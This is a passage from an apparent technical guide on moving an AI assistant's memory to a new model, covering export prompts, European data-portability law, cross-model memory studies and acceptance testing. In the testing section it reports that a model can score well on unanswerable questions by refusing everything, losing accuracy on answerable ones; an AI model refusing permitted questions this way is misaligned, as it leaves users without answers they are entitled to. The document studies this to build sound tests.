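An old model also cannot confirm what its notes originally meant. If the developer in the invented example asked model A what it had meant by "values discretion", model A would have no access to the original conversation and would compose a plausible explanation from those two words. Its answer would be evidence of how model A interprets the entry, which is useful for comparison with model B, but not evidence of what the user said.

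For most products, the practical choice is to keep the old model running alongside the new one during the notice period. The old model can continue handling the few tasks that the new one gets wrong while someone corrects the memory entries that cause those errors. The drawback of keeping the old model longer than necessary is that it will go on adding entries the way it did before.

### Exporting a memory through a prompt

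A user who switches to another company's assistant usually has to rely on the old assistant's own account of its memory. Anthropic provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant. Willison (2026) quoted the prompt on his blog and commented that the import feature "is a prompt".

Under the prompt, the old assistant must list every stored memory, with the date it was saved if available, and keep the user's own words "verbatim where possible". The list must cover instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and corrections. The assistant must not summarise, group or omit entries, and must end by confirming whether the list is complete.

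These instructions address the right risks, but the old model still composes the reply. If its memory contains only "values discretion", copying that phrase exactly doesn't recover anything the user said. The prompt also asks for "any context you've learned about me from past conversations", so the model may draw new conclusions as it writes and list them alongside months-old entries. The model also generates the confirmation that the list is complete, and it may not have seen the whole store.

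The requested format doesn't record who made each claim or whether a model inferred it. It dates each entry by when the note was written, which may be later than the conversation. Since Anthropic allows users to edit the prompt, a user could ask the old assistant to list stored entries separately, put her exact words in quotation marks, and add no new conclusions. She would still need her old conversations to check the result.

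If a product shows its memory on a settings page, copying it directly is safer than having a model write it out. According to Anthropic, Claude's settings display the memory exactly as Claude sees it. The company also suggests asking Claude in a chat to write out its memories verbatim, but the model could change the text as it does so.

The memory can change again when Claude extracts its own entries from the pasted text. Anthropic warns that this experimental feature may not always incorporate everything. A remark the user made to her old assistant could be written down three times, in the original note, the export and the new entry. She should save the exported text as a file, because it may be the only evidence of which step introduced a mistake.

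Google uses the same method for one of its two imports. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines the company's launch demonstration. The pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of stored memories. Gaertner argues that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". That fairly describes the inferred entries, but some of the others may well be the user's own instructions, and without sources in the log, the next assistant cannot tell the two apart.

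### Moving the conversations instead

Most chatbots also let users download their conversations. *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) describes the usual export as a structured file of prompts, responses, timestamps and references to files. In December 2025, it reported that no chatbot could import such a file. In October 2026, *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that Google and Meta now accepted chat files from other services, while Claude accepted a summary of the memory.

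Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to transfer a full chat history. The user downloads an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads it to Gemini, where she can search and continue the old chats. She can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes. In April 2026 the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and in work or school accounts. In November 2026, Google's *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* still offered both chat files and AI summaries as ways to move.

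The chat file is much the more faithful of the two. It contains the user's exact words about leaving her firm, so the new assistant doesn't have to rely on model A's interpretation. But it may lack information that exists only in the old memory, such as a correction she made on a settings page or a note drawn from a chat she has since deleted. She should therefore also carry over a short list of her current instructions and corrections, preferably one she writes herself.

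The full archive also exposes far more about the user. If she wants the new assistant to know about her work, she has to hand over every conversation about her health too, unless she edits the file first. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity and uses this data to improve its services, including by training AI models.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory for this purpose. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those that mention health, money or a location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a clean file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's device, but the user has to install the programming language Python and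 review the conversations one by one. The Center presents the tool as a demonstration to prompt AI companies to act.

Choosing conversations by topic can distort the record. Suppose a user says in March that she may leave her firm, then says in June that she has decided to stay, in a chat that also covers a medical appointment. If she removes the June chat because it mentions her health, the March remark becomes the latest evidence about her plans. Redacting only the medical passage would avoid this. Keyword rules can also miss what is sensitive to a particular person, since "thinking of leaving the firm" contains no obvious warning word. If she kept a list of the dates on which she removed something, a later reader would at least know that the record has gaps.

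A common format would reduce some of the losses when memory moves between systems. The Data Transfer Initiative helps companies build tools for moving personal data. Its *AI & Data Portability* describes a specification for exported conversations that covers messages, context and metadata. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard for the memory itself. Under this standard, a bundle keeps any fields that the receiving system does not recognise, so a label such as "inferred by the old assistant" could pass unchanged through a product that does not use it.

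### Provided and inferred data in European law

European law gives a user a stronger claim to her conversations with an assistant than to the assistant's conclusions about her. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she has the right to receive personal data she has "provided" to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and to send it to another company. This right applies where the company processes the data by automated means under a contract or with her consent.

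The Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of EU data protection regulators, interpreted "provided" broadly in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). The word covers data a person knowingly supplies, such as an address, and data a company observes as they use its service, such as their search history. It excludes what the company infers or derives from that data, including the results of profiling or personalisation.

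On this reading, the user's message about leaving her firm and a log of when she used the assistant are both portable. The entry "Values discretion" is not portable, because a model created it by analysing her message. An entry that stores her exact instruction probably is, since copying her words adds no analysis. Paraphrases are harder to classify because the regulators wrote before assistants had memories of this kind.

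Jourova (2018), an EU commissioner who had helped negotiate the law, objected that the broad reading could go beyond what legislators had agreed. If her view prevailed, users might lose the right to move observed data, but what they type would still count as provided data.

The harm to fidelity from excluding inferred data is limited because the law still secures the source record, from which a new model can write fresh notes. Users can also see the old assistant's inferences under Article 15, which gives them a right of access to all the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty ChatGPT users used this right to obtain their histories, including the memory updates, and then donated them to researchers. But Article 15 does not give users the right to have the data sent to a competitor.

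The legal category of data can change when it moves to a new company. The Article 29 Working Party notes that the new company can treat data received under the portability right as "provided by" the person, so she may move it again. A user who pastes model A's summary into a new assistant has also knowingly supplied it. "User is leaving her firm" could therefore become portable data at the second company, although it was an inference at the first. This rule is sensible for deciding what she may take with her, but the new assistant should not treat the legal label as evidence that she made the statement.

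A company answering a portability request has no specific duty to check the data's quality before sending it, although a general duty of accuracy already applies. The receiving company may refuse the data, and should keep only what its service needs. It must not use information about other people for its own purposes. A chat archive full of remarks about colleagues and relatives therefore brings obligations that a list of the user's own preferences might not.

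Direct transfer between companies is still rare. The GDPR requires it only where technically feasible, and DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes it as mostly a work in progress. Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, requiring very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to provide continuous, real-time portability. A user could then run two assistants side by side and supply both with the same conversations. But Bendinelli reported in December 2025 that the EU had not yet designated any AI assistant as a service covered by these rules.

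Designation would probably not let the user obtain the assistant's notes. The European Data Protection Board and European Commission (2025) have drafted joint guidelines on how the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR fit together. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft applies Article 6(9) to data that users provide or generate through their activity, but not to derived or inferred data.

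An organisation that uses an agent may have to rely on its contract instead, because the GDPR protects individuals. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that, under the EU's Data Act, cloud service contracts must list all the data that customers can take with them. The provider may exclude data about the internal workings of its service if disclosure would risk revealing trade secrets. A provider could try to apply this exemption to an agent's memory entries, so an organisation should make sure the contract lists them, along with their provenance, before the agent starts writing them.

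### Matching the route to the memory

Different memories in one store may need to be moved in different ways, because a deadline, a prohibition and an impression of someone's character carry different risks. The recommendations in the table below do not include rewriting old notes without the source record, because that repaired none of the 48 histories in either direction.

| Situation | Route | Check first |
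|---|---|---|
| The memory consists of transcripts or chunks, and only the reader changes | Hand it over unchanged | Transcripts fit the new context window; searches find the right passages |
| The embedder changes | Keep the text and convert every chunk again | The new index is complete before the switch |
| The notes have passed an audit, or the new model writes worse notes | Hand them over unchanged | The new model can use them, tested in the direction of the move |
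| The notes have gaps, and the source record survives | Rebuild from the source record and keep the old notes for comparison | The new model can finish the longest history |
| The notes have gaps, and the source record is gone | Hand them over in their existing words, marked as unconfirmed | The principal confirms any permission before the agent uses it |
| Entries are dates, amounts, permissions or restrictions on audience | Use a fixed schema filled from the source record, with exact wording attached | The schema has a field for every condition |
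| Entries describe personality or style | Keep dated quotations and examples | The principal recognises the description |
| The new model misreads important entries | Keep the old model for those tasks while someone corrects the entries | The old model's retirement date |
| The user changes company, and the new one accepts chat files | Move selected conversations and a list of current instructions | No later correction is missing from the selection |
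| The user changes company, and the new one accepts only text | Copy the displayed memory, and use a prompt only if there is no display | The text names the old assistant as its author |

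## Testing how the new model reads the memory

Two models may give the same entry different weight, so besides checking the stored text, the developer has to give the new model tasks and watch how it uses the memory.

### The same memory in different models

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether eight current models, given identical memories, could tell when a preference applied. Each of the 1,227 pairs in the benchmark keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other. In one pair, the memory records that the user will drink only hand-poured single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to order at a market stall. The user's wristband has enough credit for that coffee in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

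When eight models chose from four ready-made replies, the best model got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs and the worst in 23.6%. All eight had the same memories and the same choice of replies, so the gap comes from the models.

The models did much worse when they wrote a reply than when they chose one. They handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and every model relied on the preference in both situations at least 71% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose the right coffee reply each time, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. The scoring was strict, since even implicit reliance on the preference counted as a failure in the second situation. But the pattern persisted in pairs where a model had chosen both replies correctly, so models that would have passed a multiple-choice test still misused the memory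 when they wrote their own replies.

Memory can also change answers that should not depend on it. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of emotional understanding, in which each question describes an event and asks what the person involved would most likely feel. They removed nine of the 42 questions because human annotators thought the answers might reasonably vary between groups of people. Fifteen models answered the rest both without memory and with profiles of 30 invented users. Each profile had an advantaged version, with wealth and connections, and a disadvantaged one. Adding the profiles significantly changed the results of 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse.

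Three of the models had the same score without a profile:

| Profile in memory | Llama 3.2 90B | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85% | 84.85% | 84.85% |
| Advantaged user | 64.91% | 81.62% | 83.33% |
| Disadvantaged user | 62.24% | 76.57% | 82.03% |

A developer who compared these models without memory would have considered them interchangeable. Some of the other significant changes were tiny, such as Phi-4-mini's drop of less than half a point, while GPT-OSS 20B improved by about six points. These models are older, so the effects may differ in size for current ones, but the variation between models is still a good reason to test the new model with a memory in place.

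Saved memories can influence answers on topics that no entry mentions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, had ChatGPT save opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked eight questions about other subjects. Answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for accounts with Republican-leaning opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often for accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. The study was small, qualitative and limited to GPT-4o, but an acceptance test should still include a few ordinary requests that seem unrelated to the memory.

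### Lessons passed between models

Other studies tested whether one model can use lessons another model learned from its own work. Their results disagree, partly because the studies changed different things.

In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write lessons from their attempts at sample problems, then tested the lessons on new problems. Qwen2.5 7B solved 52.2% of a set of maths problems without lessons, 60.0% with its own lessons and 50.6% with lessons from the larger Qwen2.5 32B. The larger model's lessons raised its own score from 63.8% to 69.6%, so they apparently suited the model that wrote them better than the smaller one.

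*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) tested coding agents that exchanged general advice, such as writing a quick test before submitting a fix. On average, every model did better with another model's advice than with none, but the gains were usually smaller than with its own advice.

*ViLoMem* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested memories that recorded models' mistakes on problems with images. A small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, did best with notes about two other models' mistakes, scoring 1.36 points higher on one benchmark and 1.33 higher on another than with notes about its own. However, the same large Qwen models wrote all the notes, so the experiment changed whose mistakes the notes described but not which model worded them. Notes about two models may also have covered a wider range of mistakes than notes about one.

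*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 with each other's memories on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks. After each failure, the agent had received the correct sequence of actions and written a rule from it. Both models improved with the other's rules. The study comes from the company that makes the memory system, and each condition ran only once.

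| Study and reader | No memory | Another model's memory | Own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 52.2% | 50.6% | 60.0% |
| Chang and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, maths | 27.4% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: GPT-5-mini, coding | 51.5% | 51.8% or 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: DeepSeek V3.2, coding | 48.6% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Kim and colleagues: Qwen3-Coder, coding | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
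| Bo and colleagues: Qwen3-VL 8B, college subjects | 65.5% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Bo and colleagues: Qwen3-VL 8B, visual maths | 77.8% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Tablan and colleagues: Mistral Large, banking | 6.4% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Tablan and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 5, banking | 24.8% | 31.4% | 39.7% |

The banking scores for a model's own memory are averages over four rounds, starting from an empty store, so they understate how much the finished store helped. Even in the fourth round, Mistral Large solved 23 of the 97 tasks (24%) with its own rules, fewer than it solved with Claude's rules.

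Other results are just as mixed. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Claude corrected transcripts more accurately with a memory written by a MiniMax model, which reduced word errors from 6.68% to 6.08%, and did better still with a memory it had written itself. On clean recordings, where little remained to correct, a memory made no difference or did slight harm. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) exchanged memories between two models under four memory methods in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*. The models did better with the other model's memory than with no memory in six of the eight cases, and better than with their own in four.

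### Separating the writer from the mismatch

A low score with an inherited memory may mean that the old model wrote poor notes, or that the new model has trouble with notes that served the old one well. To tell these apart, a developer needs both models to read both memories. Let s(w, r) be the score of reader r with a memory by writer w. The advantage of B's writing over A's, averaged over the two readers, is

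W = ½ {[s(B, A) − s(A, A)] + [s(B, B) − s(A, B)]}.

The average advantage of reading one's own memory instead of the other model's is

M = ½ {[s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + [s(B, B) − s(A, B)]}.

For the notes in Goyal and Ray's experiment, with Llama as A and Qwen as B, W is ½(9.9 + 13.3) = 11.6 points and M is ½(−9.9 + 13.3) = 1.7 points, so the quality of the writing mattered far more than the match. For Kim and colleagues' coding results, with DeepSeek V3.2 as A and GPT-5-mini as B, W is about 0.75 points and M is about 1.75. The match mattered more here, but differences this small could be due to chance because the averages cover at most 300 tasks.

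Chang and colleagues did not test the 32B model with the 7B model's lessons, so their main results do not allow this calculation. In a separate test, they built lessons by comparing the two models' attempts at the same problem and varied only which model worded them. The 7B model solved 74.4% of a set of coding problems with the 32B model's wording and 65.9% with its own. A stronger model's wording was therefore not harmful in itself. The inherited maths lessons may have caused trouble because they described a way of working that the smaller model could not follow.

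The four-way comparison will also work for personal memory, although the numbers won't apply there. It takes little work because the old model's notes already exist and the new model can write its own from a sample of the source record.

### Building an acceptance test

The new model may start work once it passes an acceptance test. The test consists of tasks for the agent that check the significant properties chosen before the move, and the right answers come from the source record rather than from the old model's behaviour.

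A test for a general-purpose assistant might have 200 items:

| Type of item | Number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | 40 | Dates, certainty, revisions and links between facts |
| Requests to which a permission or prohibition applies | 60 | Exact wording, conditions and audience |
| The same requests in circumstances where it does not apply | 60 | Whether the agent extends an instruction too far |
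| Questions whose right answer is "not known" | 40 | Over-inference and deletion requests |

Pairing requests that call for a stored preference with requests that don't prevents a model from passing by always applying the preference or always ignoring it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists reasons an agent should leave out a personal detail: it may be irrelevant, repetitive, out of date, sensitive, socially inappropriate or something the user has asked the system to remove. For example, a hotel recommendation should not mention the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery.

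Some preferences should affect an answer without dominating it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring a preference, letting it support the answer and letting it dominate. The developer can write the expected role beside each item. For example, a preference for short replies might make an answer about medication briefer, but the answer should still include the dosage.

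The test needs answerable questions as well as "not known" ones, because a model can score well on the latter by refusing everything. When Tan and colleagues added a fixed hint about unanswerable questions, the share of these that DeepSeek V3.2 handled acceptably rose from 19.5% to 60.7%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 51.0% to 44.7%. With both the hint and one of the memory methods, it handled 87.5% of unanswerable questions acceptably, but its accuracy on answerable ones was only 38.0%.

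The developer should also run every item with the memory removed. If the agent gives the same correct answer without it, the item doesn't test how the agent reads the memory. This control isn't enough for a prohibition on revealing a secret, because an agent can't reveal a secret it doesn't know. The developer can instead remove only the prohibition and keep the secret in memory. If the agent then reveals the secret, the prohibition was what had prevented it.

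Few people have given an assistant 60 permissions and prohibitions, so a developer can run the full test on invented users or volunteers, and then run a short test on each principal's riskiest entries.

### Running both models on the same items

Both models should work from the same snapshot of the store, with the same tools and the same standing instructions. The instructions can greatly affect the results. *PersistBench* (2026) includes one version that tells a model to ignore all memories by default, and another that tells it a personalised response is always better than a generic one. If the old model ran with the first and the new one with the second, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between the instructions. Lu and colleagues found that a stricter prompt reduced how often Claude Opus 5 chose a reply based on an inapplicable preference, from 11.5% to 3.6%. If the new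 model will be deployed with different instructions, the developer should repeat the test with those.

Each item should start in a fresh session with a restored copy of the store, so that one answer cannot affect the next. The agent should write its own replies and use simulated versions of its tools, so that it does not send a real email if it fails an item.

Items that test prohibitions need more than one run. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the violation, and five runs have a 41% chance. Running the old model twice gives a baseline for how much results vary when the model and memory stay the same.

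The test may be faulty. Before their main experiment, Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and fell further as they corrupted more of the store. These checks exposed four bugs, including one that cut answers short and another that reused old responses. A developer can do something similar by deleting a prohibition from a copy of the store. If the score stays the same, the test isn't measuring what it should.

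### Testing the invented example

Suppose the company had tested model B in October 2026, before the upgrade. It would have given model B the old entry, "User is leaving her firm; values discretion", and a corrected one with the user's own words from March. She had said that she was thinking of leaving in 2027, and "don't mention it in drafts for colleagues".

| Request | Right response | Sign of failure |
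|---|---|---|
| "What have I told you about leaving, and when?" | In March 2026 she was thinking of leaving in 2027 | The agent treats the departure as settled or gives no date |
| "Draft a plan of next year's work for my team" | A plan that gives no hint of her departure | A handover section, or a year in which she has no tasks |
| "Draft a plan of next year's work, just for me" | A plan that may allow for her leaving | The agent refuses to discuss it, or assumes she will go |
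| "Draft a letter to a client about next year" | The agent leaves the subject out, or asks her first | The letter mentions her departure |
| "Does my manager know I may leave?" | Not known | The agent says yes or no |

The second and third requests differ only in their audience. An agent with no memory would probably pass the second request, so a pass there counts only if the agent shows in another response that it knows about her plans. The company should also try the second request after removing the instruction but keeping the March statement.

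If both models reveal the departure to the team when they read the old entry, and neither does when they read the corrected one, the entry is at fault and the company should replace it. If model B still reveals the departure with the corrected entry but model A does not, the two models read the same words differently. The company could then state the rule more plainly, have software hold back any draft that uses the entry and is addressed to colleagues, or keep model A for that work.

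The client letter is less clear-cut. Suppose model A asks the user first and model B leaves the subject out. Both responses are acceptable, so the test should record a difference rather than a failure.

### What the numbers can show

Suppose that model B respects the permission or prohibition in all 60 requests to which one applies. Its true failure rate could still be about 5%. If the rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

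p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If the new model makes no errors on 60 items, the upper limit on its error rate is 4.9% at 95% confidence. One error would raise that limit to 7.7%, and bringing it below 1% would take 299 items with no errors.

The calculation also assumes that every item provides new information. If the 60 items consist of five variations on each of 12 prohibitions, and the model treats all five variations alike, the developer has in effect run only 12 items. No failures in 12 items would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. For the same reason, Lu and colleagues grouped pairs that shared a preference when calculating confidence intervals. Repeated runs of one item help to find occasional failures, but they don't count as extra items either.

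Comparing the two models calls for a different calculation. Suppose that across the 200 items, model B fails 14 that model A passed and passes 5 that model A failed. On the other 181 items, both pass or both fail. Model B's score is therefore 4.5 points lower. The exact version of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 19 items on which the models differ. If neither model were better, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

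p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(19, k) / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.064,

where C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 19 items.

The difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the models are equally good. It would have been significant if one of the five gains had been a loss (p = 0.019), and a common approximation gives a significant result for the original results (p = 0.039). The developer should therefore choose the calculation and threshold before seeing any results.

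Someone should also read all 14 losses, whatever the p-value. One might be a forgotten film preference and another a draft that told colleagues about a medical diagnosis, and five better answers about restaurants wouldn't make up for the disclosure. The average helps the developer decide whether model B reads memory worse in general. When model B violates a prohibition, the developer needs to know whether that failure will happen again, and can find out by rerunning the item and several close variations.

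### Who judges the answers

Software can check some items without a judge, such as whether the agent deleted an email or booked an appointment, and whether a date matches the source record. Searching for particular words can also catch some disclosures, but a search for "leaving" would miss a handover plan that reveals a departure without using that word.

The principal can judge whether an answer respects her wishes and correct the record, but she may let an error pass if it flatters her. Few people would object to "values discretion", so the user in the example might approve it without noticing that her instruction was missing. She may also have changed her mind since March. If she says in October that she never seriously meant to leave, that is a new statement rather than a correction of the old one.

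Specific questions work better than asking whether a profile sounds like her. The developer can show her two drafts without naming the models, then ask which she would send and whether either contains something the recipient should not know. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly collected users' preferences among responses that used the same kind of memory in different ways, then used those preferences to train a model that scores answers.

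Most developers will also need a model to grade answers, because no user will read 200 of them several times. To decide whether a draft respects "values discretion", the grading model must also interpret those two words, as models A and B did. A grader from model B's family may misread them in the same way as model B. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade all eight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

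The developer can narrow the judge's task by giving it the principal's original words and the expected behaviour instead of the stored entry. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) does this for changed preferences. Its judge receives the old preference, the new one, the question and a reference answer, and decides whether the assistant followed the new preference.

The judge also needs to be tested, because models behaved so differently when they checked memory entries. People can label a sample of answers, including some with planted disclosures, and count how many breaches the judge catches. If it catches 80% of them, a clean result on 60 items is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6.1%, compared with 4.9% if it catches every breach. A person should read every breach the judge reports and a sample of the answers it passes.

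### Sign-off

Before running the test, the company should write down which results will block the migration. A reasonable rule is that any confirmed breach of a permission or prohibition blocks it until someone has dealt with the cause, even if the old model failed the same item. For other items, the company can accept a small net loss if the new model is better in ways that matter to its users. The rule should specify how large a loss is acceptable.

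Whoever is responsible for launching the new model has a reason to approve it, so someone else should also sign off. For an individual user, the second approver could be a privacy or safety reviewer at the company, and the user could confirm the few entries that could harm her most. An organisation should name one of its own staff as the second approver.

If the developer rewords a memory entry until model B passes a test item it had failed, passing that item shows little about how the model will handle similar requests. The developer should therefore keep some items aside to test the fix, and rerun the rest in case the new wording has caused a failure elsewhere.

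### A trial period and a way back

A trial can start with model B drafting responses that nobody sends, while model A keeps doing the work. Model B can then take over low-risk tasks, asking for confirmation before it contacts anyone or deletes anything.

A trial covers requests that the test's designers did not think of, but it cannot replace the test. If the user writes to her team about future plans once a week, her instruction matters only four times in a four-week trial. Even if the model follows it all four times, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

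The new model also writes its own memories. *MIGRO* observes that replacing a model changes how an agent both interprets and extends its history. During the trial, the developer should mark every entry that model B writes and check a sample against the conversations, or model B's mistakes will carry over into the next migration.

To go back to model A, the developer should restore the old snapshot, then add the user's new statements and corrections from the source record, because the snapshot has nothing she said after the switch. Model B's interpretations of those statements should be left out. The developer also has to apply any deletion requests to the snapshot. If the user asked the assistant during the trial to forget a former colleague, for example, restoring the snapshot unchanged could bring back the memory of him.

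Rolling back to model A cannot undo an email that model B has already sent. Rollback also becomes impossible once the provider retires model A, so the trial should end and someone should make the final decision well before then.

### The migration report

The developer should record the migration in a short report that stays with the memory. The next developer will need it to work out whether a problem is new or inherited. For the invented example, it might contain the following:

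| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| What changed | Model B replaced model A; the company corrected one entry from the user's message of 12 March 2026 |
| What stayed the same | Standing instructions, tools and search index, with version numbers; checksums for unchanged entries |
| The test | 200 general items and five about this entry, with the number of runs and the rules for passing |
| Results | Every item on which the models differed, as well as the totals |
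| Judges | The judging model, its error rate on labelled answers, and who read the failures |
| Unresolved | Whether her instruction also covers letters to clients |
| Approval | Who signed, and on what date |
| Way back | Where the snapshot is, and the last day on which model A will be available |

The user needs a much shorter version, with a notice that the model has changed, the corrected entry beside the old one, and a question for her about client letters. The full report may quote her and describe what she wants to keep private, so it needs the same protection and deletion rules as the memory.
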